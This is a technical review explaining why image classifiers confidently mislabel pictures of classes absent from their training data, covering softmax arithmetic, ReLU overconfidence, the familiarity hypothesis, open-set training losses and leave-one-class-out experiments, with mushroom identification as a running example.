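# How classifiers confidently mislabel classes missing from their training data, and whether people would make the same mistakes

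## What it means for a class to be missing

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a list of categories, or classes, that its developers fix before training. They train it by showing a neural network many labeled photographs and adjusting the network until its answers match the labels. A known class is on the list and has examples in the training data. A missing class is any other kind of thing, with no label on the list and no examples in the training data. The classifier can only output known labels, so it gives one of them to a picture of a missing class, often with high confidence.

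A mushroom app might learn from photographs of several hundred species that don't include the deadly death cap. If a forager photographs a death cap, the app cannot answer "death cap", so it returns whichever of its own species scores highest. If that species is edible, the forager may eat the mushroom. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková et al., 2024), a benchmark built from Danish fungus records, notes that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can kill, while the opposite mistake at worst means going home without mushrooms.

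Such gaps are routine. The Atlas of Danish Fungi, where the records come from, keeps adding species. Picek and colleagues therefore train on observations up to the end of 2021, test on later ones, and mark every species without training examples as "unknown". They also moved 2,427 species with fewer than five training observations into a separate collection, so a classifier trained only on the main collection has no label for them either. *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025), a paper written for a fungus-recognition contest, reports that rare or poorly recorded species make up roughly 20 percent of confirmed observations and that training sets often lack them.

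There is some evidence that errors by mushroom identification apps harm people. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, a test of three apps on 78 specimens, reports an increase in poisonings after apps identified poisonous species as edible. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a clinical review, cites a warning from the French agency ANSES against eating mushrooms that only an app has identified. Neither source distinguishes between errors on species missing from the training data and errors on species included in it, so they show that misidentification is dangerous but not whether missing classes cause it.

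### From picture to label

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier as two steps in a row. A feature extractor first turns the picture into a long list of numbers. These numbers are the features, and each one records how strongly a unit of the network responds to some pattern in the input. In a mushroom classifier, one unit might respond to pale gills and another to a ring around the stem, though nobody assigns these patterns by hand; they emerge from training. A final layer then combines the features into K raw scores, one for each of the K known classes. These scores are the logits, written z₁ to z_K. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

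$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The class with the largest p_k becomes the label, and that largest value is the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a classifier has three known classes (field mushroom, parasol and chanterelle) and produces the logits 4, 1 and 0 for a picture. Softmax converts these to 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent, so the label is "field mushroom" with 93.6 percent confidence. If the picture actually shows a death cap, the calculation is the same, because there is no logit for death caps and the three probabilities must still sum to one. The 93.6 percent is field mushroom's share on the assumption that one of the three classes is right, which is false for this picture.

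The features are similarly limited, because training favors patterns that tell the known classes apart and does nothing to encourage patterns that would only help to recognize something else. For example, Li and colleagues note that a cat-and-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. In a small experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped so heavily with those of cats that a standard distance measure on the features separated dogs from the known classes barely better than chance (0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing).

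Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs lead a network to spread its probability thinly across the classes, because of how training shapes the logits. With K classes, the confidence can fall as low as 1/K. Their examples include a photograph of rocks that a network labeled as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish that it labeled as a hammerhead shark.

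Developers can add an "other" label, trained on assorted pictures of other things. This can help with the kinds of things they thought to collect. But Bendale and Boult argue that nobody can collect examples of every unknown object, and Li and colleagues, who examined classifiers with an added "unseen" class, conclude that the basic mismatch remains.

The fuller task is called open-set recognition. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, defines it as requiring the same system to classify inputs from known classes accurately and detect inputs that belong to none of them. A toy version uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Researchers train a system on six of the ten digits, then require it to recognize those six and reject the other four.

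The simplest approach is to reject any input whose top score falls below a threshold. Flora Incognita, a plant identification app, does something similar. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the app gives no suggestion when its best score is below 0.2, and more than one when the score is between 0.2 and 0.7. Bendale and Boult object that thresholds reject uncertain predictions, which is not the same as rejecting unknown classes. How much this matters depends on the data. On fungi, the best-performing score that Picek and colleagues tried (the largest logit, rather than the largest probability) ranked a random photograph of a known species above a random photograph of a missing one 83.9 percent of the time. This is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but a forager would need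 a much more reliable score.

### Absent from the classifier, from the search, or only in part

Researchers use much the same vocabulary for three different situations, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

In the strict case, the class is absent from both the training data and the labels the classifier can output. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The picture is a valid photograph, but it belongs to a different task. None of the network's labels is correct, so its accuracy on such pictures is always zero. Researchers can only study which wrong label it gives and how confidently.

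A class can also be present in the training data but missing from the inputs that researchers search for failures. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, built a method that searches a chosen pool of inputs for ones that a classifier labels with a chosen confidence. One of their experiments used CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and a classifier trained on all three shapes. They removed the cubes from the pool, then looked for scenes in which the classifier was highly confident that there was one cube. Every scene they found had to be an error, so nobody needed to check it by hand. In one scene, a shiny red cylinder near the front caused the error; when the researchers deleted it, the confidence dropped to 29.0 percent. The right answer was available to the classifier, which had trained on examples of it. Removing the cubes was a way to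 find ordinary mistakes, so these mistakes are only weak evidence about classes that never appeared in training.

A known class can also have gaps. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Color alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to rely on color and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Because the label "dog" already exists, training on photographs of white dogs could fix this without a new label. More photographs would not be enough for the death cap, because the app would also need a new label or some way to reject the picture.

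A gap in the training data for a known class is easily confused with a missing class. In *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples*, Abrahao, Wang and colleagues (2021) write about "hidden classes" and treat their problem as the same one that open-set recognition addresses. Yet in one of their examples, a model trained on white dogs and black cats labels a black dog as a cat. The training data in that example includes dogs, just no black ones. Their working definition permits this because it counts any separable cluster in feature space as a class. Gawlikowski and colleagues keep the two apart, listing variation in real-world situations and unknown data as separate sources of uncertainty.

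The distinction matters when comparing classifiers with people. Someone who sees the white dog can correctly answer "dog", so the classifier's error is one that a person would not make. Someone who sees the bird and may answer only "cat" or "dog" has to be wrong too. Whether the person and the classifier would be wrong in the same way is an interesting question only in this second case.

### Errors with and without a warning

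Lakkaraju and colleagues, following earlier work by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, divide errors by their confidence. A known unknown is an input that the classifier labels wrongly with low confidence. A user who sees the low number can hold off, or ask an expert. An unknown unknown is an input that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence, so that nothing in the output warns of the error. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, put this formally. Let M(x) be the label that the classifier gives to input x, y the true class, c(x) the confidence and τ a threshold. Then x is an unknown unknown when

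$$M(x) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad c(x) > \tau$$

The first condition always holds for a missing class, so whether an error counts as an unknown unknown depends only on the classifier's confidence and the threshold τ. A death cap labeled "field mushroom" at 80 percent confidence is an unknown unknown if τ is 0.7 and a known unknown if τ is 0.9. A count of unknown unknowns therefore means little unless τ is reported with it.

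Missing classes are only one source of such errors. Bansal and Weld list biased training data, differences between the training and test data, and classifiers that are not expressive enough for the task.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary, unaltered photographs of missing classes that a classifier confidently mislabels. They started with a large version of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and removed every picture belonging to the 1,000 classes on which most ImageNet classifiers train. From the rest, they kept the pictures that ResNet-50, a widely used network, assigned to one of those 1,000 classes with high confidence, and then chose 2,000 visually clear ones by hand. These include pictures of verdigris, the green film on old copper, and of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks somewhat like the known class triceratops. Because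 the selection kept only confident errors, the collection shows that such errors exist but not how common they are.

The term "unknown unknown" can confuse anyone reading across fields. In open-set recognition, it usually means a class rather than an error. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), a survey, reserves it for classes about which training supplied no information, neither examples nor descriptions. Bendale and Boult use "known unknowns" for the uninteresting material that developers can put into an "other" class. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines the two meanings, describing unknown unknowns as instances from unseen classes or distributions for which the prediction is generally overconfident and false. Including overconfidence in the definition assumes something that researchers need to measure. It is clearer to use "missing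 class" for the class and "unknown unknown" for the error.

### Whether the wrong label makes sense

We can ask how confident a classifier was in a wrong label, and also whether the label makes sense to a person. A human-like confusion is a wrong label that people would also tend to choose, given the same picture and the same list of labels. A classifier's output includes its confidence but not what people would choose.

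Some wrong labels are near misses. Flora Incognita had no training on seven of the plant species that Wanigasinghe and colleagues photographed in Alberta, but it still assigned 61.5 percent of the images of those species to the right genus. Other wrong labels look absurd. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, a news report on a test of 12 apps, mentions a mushroom that an app labeled as an apple. It is unclear from the report whether that mushroom species was missing from the app's training data.

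Booth and colleagues found both kinds in a single classifier, at the same level of confidence. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories in ten categories, and trained a classifier on just five of them: pullover, dress, sandal, shirt and ankle boot. They then trained an image generator on the other five categories and searched its output for pictures that the classifier labeled with roughly 99 percent confidence. They found sneakers labeled as sandals or ankle boots, which they had expected, but also various styles of bag labeled as sandals, shirts and ankle boots. A person who had to pick from those five labels would probably call a sneaker an ankle boot, but few people seem likely to call a bag a sandal.

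That "probably" rests on intuition, which is a limited guide. In a parallel experiment, Booth and colleagues trained a classifier on the digits 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9, then searched for images of the remaining digits that it labeled confidently. They saw few reasonable confusions and suggest that the digits look too different. A person restricted to the same five answers might well call a 4 a 9, but we would have to ask people to learn what most of them would call a 5 or a 7.

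## Why the wrong answer comes out confident

A classifier has to assign one of its K known labels to a picture from a missing class, but its confidence in that label could be as low as 1/K. Instead, its confidence is often close to 100 percent, partly because of how softmax works and partly because of what networks learn.

### Only the gaps between logits count

Softmax depends on the differences between logits and not on their overall size. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels out of the fraction. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_k) makes this visible:

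$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} \exp(-(z_k - z_j))}$$

The logits 104, 101 and 100 therefore give exactly the same probabilities as the 4, 1 and 0 of the mushroom example.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an object from a known class the logits 12, 3 and 1. The largest logit exceeds the others by 9 and 11, which gives a confidence of about 99.99 percent. An object from a missing class then gets the logits 6, 1 and 0. The largest logit has halved and exceeds the others by 5 and 6, but the confidence is still about 99.1 percent, a drop of less than one percentage point.

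More classes should make high confidence harder to reach, because each added class takes a share of the probability. If a classifier has 1,000 classes and the top class's score leads all the others by 5, its confidence is only about 13 percent, and it needs a lead of about 11.5 to reach 99 percent. But networks seem to reach such leads easily. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers against copying, reports that the median probability given to all the other classes combined was about 0.006 on a dataset with 100 classes and 0.0004 on one with 200. It attributes overconfidence to the quality of the network rather than the number of classes. The second network had the advantage of pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class count, and the measurements don't cover classes missing from the training data.

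One old remedy makes confidence depend on the size of the logits. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) describes a proposal by Matan and colleagues to add a constant, exp(α), to the denominator of softmax, so that α acts like the logit of a "none of the above" answer. With α set to 8, the known object in our example keeps a confidence of 98.2 percent, while the missing-class object drops to 11.9 percent.

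This works so well because the two top logits in the example are far apart. Real differences can be much smaller. For one ImageNet class, *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports an average top logit of 8.959 for pictures that belonged to the class and 8.143 for pictures of missing classes that the network assigned to it. The comparison uses the missing-class pictures with the highest confidence, so the typical difference is probably larger.

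### What training rewards

During training, the network gets a penalty, or loss, for each labeled picture. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss approaches zero as p_y approaches 1 but never reaches zero. A network that already labels every training picture correctly can therefore still reduce its loss by widening the gaps between its logits. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which restrains this somewhat.

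The loss is computed only on the training pictures. If two networks give the same outputs on all of those but different answers for death caps, their losses are identical, so minimizing the loss does not favor the more cautious one.

Amit, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *GIM*, illustrate this with a network that sorts points on a plane. They trained it on three clusters of points, one for each class, and then showed it a fourth cluster. It confidently assigned the new points to class 3, and it was also highly confident across large areas of the plane that contained no training points. The network had learned the borders between the three classes, and it treats everything on one side of a border as the same class, however far away it is.

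### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in general for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

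Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. As there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logits are

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. Each logit changes at its own constant rate, v_k · x, so the class with the highest rate pulls steadily away from the others. The gaps grow without limit and the confidence approaches 100 percent. For example, if there are two classes, the constants are equal and the winner gains 0.2 for each unit of α, then its confidence is 88 percent at α = 10 and 99.995 percent at α = 50.

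The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same v_k within a region; a match would be very unusual in a trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, and the exceptions are those in which two classes tie for the highest rate. The theorem also requires that the input can grow without limit. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images.

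The researchers scaled up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers forced those values back into range, the networks were still more than 95 percent confident on at least 98.7 percent of the images.

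Softmax alone doesn't cause this. Hein and colleagues also analyzed radial basis function networks, which compute their logits from the distance between the input and stored training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so the confidence falls to about 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Dividing all the logits by a constant "temperature", a common correction, doesn't help in the ReLU case because the gaps between them still grow without limit, though more slowly.

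Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found an apparently opposite effect in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested networks on eight datasets with increasingly unusual inputs, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data, the predictions tended to move toward the class frequencies in the training set, which would be 10 percent each for ten equally common classes. Those frequencies are the best guess without any information about the input. Kang and colleagues explain that unusual inputs match the network's weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms determine the output.

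The two results are compatible because Hein and colleagues let inputs grow without limit, while the theory of Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of limited size. Limited size is the more realistic assumption for photographs, so Hein and colleagues' theorem is probably not the main reason that ordinary pictures of missing classes get high confidence. However, Kang and colleagues studied altered versions of known classes, not missing classes, and they say it isn't yet clear when one can rely on the drift toward caution.

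### Missing classes that resemble known ones

Hein and colleagues also measured how confident normally trained networks and networks with additional training on noise were, on average, on ordinary pictures from other datasets. The additional training pushed the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes on noise images and on the nearby images it labeled most confidently. One of their networks learned to classify handwritten digits, and another learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

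| Known classes | Test pictures | Average confidence, normal training | Average confidence, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Digits | Handwritten characters, including letters | 82.1% | 75.2% |
| Digits | Clothing | 65.4% | 23.9% |
| Digits | Noise | 46.3% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
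| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

The normally trained digit network was more confident on pictures that looked more like digits. The photograph network followed this pattern less consistently, as it was more confident about noise than about other objects. Noise training reduced confidence on noise to 10 percent, the lowest possible value with ten classes. But it did not reduce confidence on photographs of other objects, and reduced it only a little on handwritten letters.

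Missing classes that resemble known ones are a different problem from inputs that are far from all the training data. A wolf is close to the training data of a classifier trained on dogs but not wolves. Its fur, pointed ears and muzzle activate many of the same features that raise the "dog" logit for dogs. Making the network less confident far from its training data does not lower its confidence that the wolf is a dog.

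More recent papers report the same difficulty. *SphOR* (2025) describes a "familiarity trap", in which networks confuse new categories with very similar known ones, often with high confidence. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) measures uncertainty by how much a network's prediction changes when its parameters are changed slightly. This separates many known and unknown inputs, but the scores overlap when the unknown inputs closely resemble known classes. The paper attributes this to the overlap between the classes rather than to the uncertainty measure. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), which reviews earlier work by Pearce and colleagues, also reports that overlapping features matter more than excessive confidence far from the data.

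### The familiarity hypothesis

The largest logit tends to be lower for objects from missing classes, which makes it a fairly good signal of whether an object is new. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that this works mainly because the network fails to find familiar features, not because it detects new ones.

Each logit is a weighted sum of the features. A new object usually activates fewer of the features that raise the logit of any known class, so its largest logit is lower. The network may have no feature for what makes the object new. A death cap could get a lower "field mushroom" logit because it lacks some of the field mushroom's features, but if no feature responds to the sac at the base of its stem, the sac has no effect.

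Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. For each picture, they counted how many features had an activation above 1. The average was about 10 for pictures of known classes and about 6 for pictures of the four missing classes, so the network still responded to the missing classes, but more weakly.

A second experiment tested whether the lost activity came from the object or the background. It used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which people have outlined each object. The network was trained on eight classes, including birds, dogs and trains, but not on seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. The researchers blurred the object in each picture of a known class, left the background alone and recorded how each feature changed. A feature that weakened was responding to the object's presence, while one that strengthened was responding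 to its absence.

They then took the missing-class picture with the lowest top logit and compared each feature's contribution with its average for the class the network chose. Missing familiar features, meaning those that respond to the object's presence and count in favor of the class, accounted for 6.232 logit units of the shortfall, or about 83 percent. Another 1.114 came from features that respond to the object's absence and count against the class. The two remaining combinations contributed 0.130 and 0.050.

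This was the most extreme picture of 857, but the same kind of feature explained nearly all the variation across the rest. At the other end of the range, some missing-class pictures activated the familiar features more strongly than the average known-class picture. Their top logits did not fall, so even a score based on the logits would miss them.

The hypothesis also fits the arithmetic of softmax. When an object activates fewer familiar features, the top logit falls, but the other logits can fall too, so the gaps may stay large. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the length of the feature vector acts like a temperature. If we ignore the constants in the final layer, halving every feature halves every logit. The logits 12, 3 and 1 become 6, 1.5 and 0.5, which still give 98.5 percent confidence. Halving them again gives 85.5 percent. Dhamija and colleagues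 found that a small digit classifier's feature vectors had an average length of 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for characters from Devanagari, a script used for Hindi. The classifier still labeled most of the Devanagari characters as digits with high confidence.

If networks detect novelty through a lack of familiarity, they should fail in predictable ways:

- A known object that is partly hidden should look new, because some of its familiar features are missing. In the PASCAL experiment, the largest logit ranked a known object above a missing-class one 67.1 percent of the time. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, this fell to 54.0 percent, close to guessing.
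- A new object next to a familiar one should go unnoticed, because the familiar object activates all the usual features.
- Small, deliberate changes to a picture of a new object should easily make it look familiar. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, confirmed that such changes easily raise the top logit.

If the hypothesis is right, a richer set of features should also help a network detect missing classes. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten classes from CIFAR-100 and another on the same ten plus 80 more. They ranked pictures by the largest logit among the original ten classes. The first network ranked a picture from a known class above one from a missing class 75.7 percent of the time, and the second did so 88.6 percent of the time. *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open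 Set Recognition* (2025) also found that more diverse features can help detect new classes.

### Whether the network has the information and discards it

Rabinowitz and colleagues think the familiarity hypothesis is incomplete. They agree that scores based on logits mostly detect a lack of familiar features, but argue that the features often contain signs of novelty that the final layer suppresses. They call this the attenuation hypothesis. To compute the logit for one class, the network multiplies each feature by a weight. Features that matter only for other classes get weights close to zero, so unusual activity in those features hardly affects the winning logit when the network sees a new object.

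To test it, they built a score from the logit and the features both before and after the multiplication by the weights, and it performed better than earlier scores on five networks. The results were more mixed when they removed parts of the score. They used a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when known pictures are labeled correctly and pictures from missing classes are rejected. With ResNet-50 and a set of missing-class photographs called NINCO, the full score reached 0.699, compared with 0.681 using only the features before weighting and 0.365 using only those after. With Hiera-H, a newer network, the same three figures were 0.812, 0.809 and 0.807. The final layer seems to discard a lot of useful information in ResNet-50 and very little in Hiera-H.

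Shin and Kim (2026) found, in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, that a classifier's confidence leaves out some information that helps to predict its errors. ViT-B/16, a widely used network, describes each picture with 768 features. Around any given picture, a tiny step changes the confidence in only one direction of this 768-dimensional space. Tiny steps in the other 767 independent directions leave it the same. This is true of any smooth score that consists of a single number, so it isn't a special defect of softmax. When Shin and Kim combined confidence with a measure of how typical the variation in those other directions was for the predicted class, the combination predicted errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests. These tests covered errors on known classes, so the results support the attenuation hypothesis only indirectly.

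On the other hand, some of the information never reaches the features. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to separate the features of known and missing classes, using examples of both, an advantage no real detector would have. Even so, it could not cleanly separate the two groups on difficult datasets, so no reweighting of the final layer would be enough for those pictures.

Researchers also disagree about whether missing classes reliably produce smaller features. Dietterich and Guyer, Dhamija and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues report that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller features. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite work that found the opposite and conclude that there is no consistent pattern. The weaker response in the CIFAR-10 experiment may therefore not occur for every network or missing class.

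### Training with examples of other classes

Since the ordinary loss says nothing about missing classes, an obvious response is to add a term that does. Dhamija and colleagues trained networks on their known classes together with pictures of extra classes, which got no label of their own. For these extra pictures, the network should give every known class the same probability. Their entropic open-set loss is

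$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } y \\ -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to an extra class} \end{cases}$$

The second line is smallest when every probability equals 1/K. It would be 3.68 for the missing-class object with logits 6, 1 and 0, compared with a minimum of 1.10, so training on such an object would push its logits closer together.

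A second version, the objectosphere loss, also controls the length of the feature vector F(x):

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x)\rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{for known classes} \\ \lVert F(x)\rVert^2 & \text{for extra classes} \end{cases}$$

Training penalizes known pictures if their features are shorter than a chosen length ξ, and extra pictures if their features have any length above zero. The number λ sets how much these penalties count. This deliberately strengthens the difference in length that Dhamija and colleagues had seen in ordinary networks.

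They first trained a small network on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the extra classes, and tested it on Devanagari characters, which were not in its training data. They set the confidence threshold so that the network accepted only 1 in 1,000 of these characters as a digit. At that threshold, a normally trained network accepted and correctly labeled none of the real digits. A network with an added "other" class accepted and correctly labeled 44.0 percent. The figure was 87.5 percent with the entropic loss and 91.1 percent with the objectosphere loss.

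The gains were much smaller on photographs. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, while half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 served as extra classes and the other half were missing. At the same threshold, normal training classified 7.1 percent of the known pictures correctly, compared with 17.8 percent for the entropic loss and 18.7 percent for the objectosphere loss. The best variant, which multiplied the confidence by the feature length, reached only 25.8 percent. When the missing classes were house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than normal training, at 23.4 percent against 29.5 percent.

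Results also depend on which extra classes the developers choose. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier with letters as the extra class protected it against photographs, but training it with photographs did not protect it against letters. This matches the noise experiments of Hein and colleagues, in which training on easy examples did little to help the network with difficult ones. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) similarly argues that developers usually pick the extra examples by rules of thumb, which don't target the inputs most likely to cause overconfidence. For a mushroom app, pictures of other pale mushrooms with gills should help more than pictures of cars, which would probably be of little use.

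## Which known class wins when a class is left out

The same network can be equally confident in a sensible wrong label and an absurd one, so explaining its confidence doesn't explain which label it gives. The direct way to study this is a leave-one-class-out experiment, in which researchers remove every picture of one class from a dataset, train a network on the rest, and then show it the removed pictures.

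Many of these experiments come from research on class unlearning, which tries to make a trained network behave as if it had never trained on a particular class. In a face recognition system, for example, each person may be a class. If someone withdraws consent, privacy law may require the company to delete that person's data, but the trained network still carries traces of it. Retraining from scratch without that person would remove the traces but takes a lot of computation, so unlearning methods alter the existing network instead. To check whether a method works, researchers usually do the full retraining once and compare the two networks. This retraining is also a leave-one-class-out experiment, although its purpose is to test unlearning.

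### Automobiles become trucks

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram (2025) retrained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 without its automobile class, and it tended to label automobiles as trucks. When they left out each of the other classes in turn, the networks again assigned most pictures of the missing class to a few similar classes. Their paper, *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*, was later revised and retitled *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (2026).

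To measure this, the researchers looked only at the logit for the known class nearest to the missing one. For automobiles, this was the truck logit. They trained a simple classifier to use this logit to separate pictures of trucks from pictures of the other known classes, then counted how many automobile pictures it classified as trucks.

| Dataset | Missing class | Nearest known class | Pictures on the nearest class's side |
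|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 3 | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Automobile | Truck | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Beaver | Shrew | 74.9% |

These percentages measure how many pictures have a logit above the border, which can differ from how many pictures get that label. Suppose the border lies at a truck logit of 5. An automobile picture with a truck logit of 6 and a ship logit of 7 counts toward the 90.1 percent, but the network labels it "ship". An automobile picture with a truck logit of 4 and every other logit below 3 doesn't count, but the network labels it "truck". The share of automobiles labeled "truck" could be higher or lower than 90.1 percent.

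The tendency also appears in networks other than ResNet-18 and classes other than automobiles. VGG19, an older network design, averaged 94.1 percent on the same test across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. When Wang and colleagues used only half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, the figure for automobiles and trucks was 83.1 percent.

Removing a class's label does not automatically make the network group its pictures with a similar class. SalUn, one of the unlearning methods in the comparison, adjusts the weights that matter most for the class to be forgotten, and it reduced the network's accuracy on forgotten classes to zero. But in the experiment with half of the training pictures, only 2.1 percent of automobiles fell on the truck side after SalUn, compared with 83.1 percent after retraining. In two-dimensional maps of the features, SalUn left the automobiles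 in a fairly separate cluster, while retraining mixed them in with the trucks. Such maps can distort distances, but these are consistent with the test results. The SalUn network had learned to tell automobiles from trucks before it lost the label, which the retrained network was never trained to do.

The examples from Wang and colleagues are better evidence that the winning classes look like the missing ones than that they are close in meaning, though the paper calls them semantically similar. The digits closest to 8 in value are 7 and 9, yet its nearest class was 3, which has a similar shape. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into broad groups, and it puts beavers with otters, seals, dolphins and whales but shrews with hamsters and mice. Beavers and shrews look somewhat alike in a tiny photograph, as both are brown and furry. Trucks resemble automobiles in both appearance and meaning, so the most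 striking result doesn't show which kind of similarity matters.

Pictures from a left-out class don't always get the same label. A network altered by the paper's own unlearning method labeled 25 percent of CIFAR-100's willow tree pictures "palm tree", 17 percent "forest" and 14 percent "oak tree". The remaining 44 percent went to other classes. The paper doesn't give these shares for a retrained network.

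### Why deleting the old label is not enough

Someone who already has a network trained on all the classes might hope to predict the winner without retraining. The obvious method is to show it an automobile, delete the probability of "automobile" and rescale the rest so that they sum to one. If f is the missing class, the rescaled probability of each remaining class y is

$$\tilde{p}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(f)}$$

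Suppose the full network gives a picture the probabilities 0.96 for automobile, 0.02 for truck, 0.01 for ship and 0.01 for cat. Dropping automobile and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.50 for truck and 0.25 each for ship and cat. This is the same as removing the automobile logit and applying softmax to the others.

The rescaled probabilities correctly predict which class the retrained network will favor, but they are spread too evenly across the classes. Wang and colleagues compared them with the probabilities from retrained networks for automobiles and for frogs. In both cases, the retrained network concentrated much more of its probability on a few classes. They also trained the full network further, using the rescaled probabilities as its target for automobile pictures. In the one-logit test, 47.2 percent of automobiles then fell on the truck side, compared with 90.1 percent for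 the retrained network.

An earlier version of the paper proposed plain rescaling as its unlearning method and reported that the results closely matched retraining. The average total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap, was between 0.02 and 0.04 for its three variants. Distances this small are hard to reconcile with the large differences reported in the revised version, which treats rescaling as inadequate.

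There is a plausible reason for the mismatch in how the full network learned. When it trains on an automobile, the cross-entropy loss pushes down the logit of every other class in proportion to that class's current probability:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_f)}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq f$$

In the invented case, the push against "truck" is twice as strong as the push against "ship" or "cat". Over many pictures, training pushes down most on the logits of the wrong classes that the network finds most probable. The full network's leftover probabilities already reflect this correction. A network that never trains on automobiles doesn't get it, so it can still give them a high truck logit.

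### Tilting the probabilities toward similar classes

Wang and colleagues correct for this by giving each remaining class a similarity score, s_y, that measures how close it is to the missing class. They multiply each rescaled probability by exp(β s_y) and renormalize:

$$q_\beta(y) = \frac{\tilde{p}(y)\,\exp(\beta s_y)}{\sum_{j \neq f} \tilde{p}(j)\,\exp(\beta s_j)}$$

β sets how strongly similarity tilts the probabilities. At β = 0, the formula returns the rescaled probabilities. The formula is equivalent to adding β s_y to each logit, so even modest differences in similarity can have a large effect when β is large.

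This example uses invented similarities to automobiles of 0.5 for truck, 0.2 for ship and 0 for cat. With β = 10, the three multipliers are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1. The products are 74.2, 1.85 and 0.25. Dividing each by their sum gives the last column below.

| Class | Similarity | β = 0 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Ship | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
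| Cat | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

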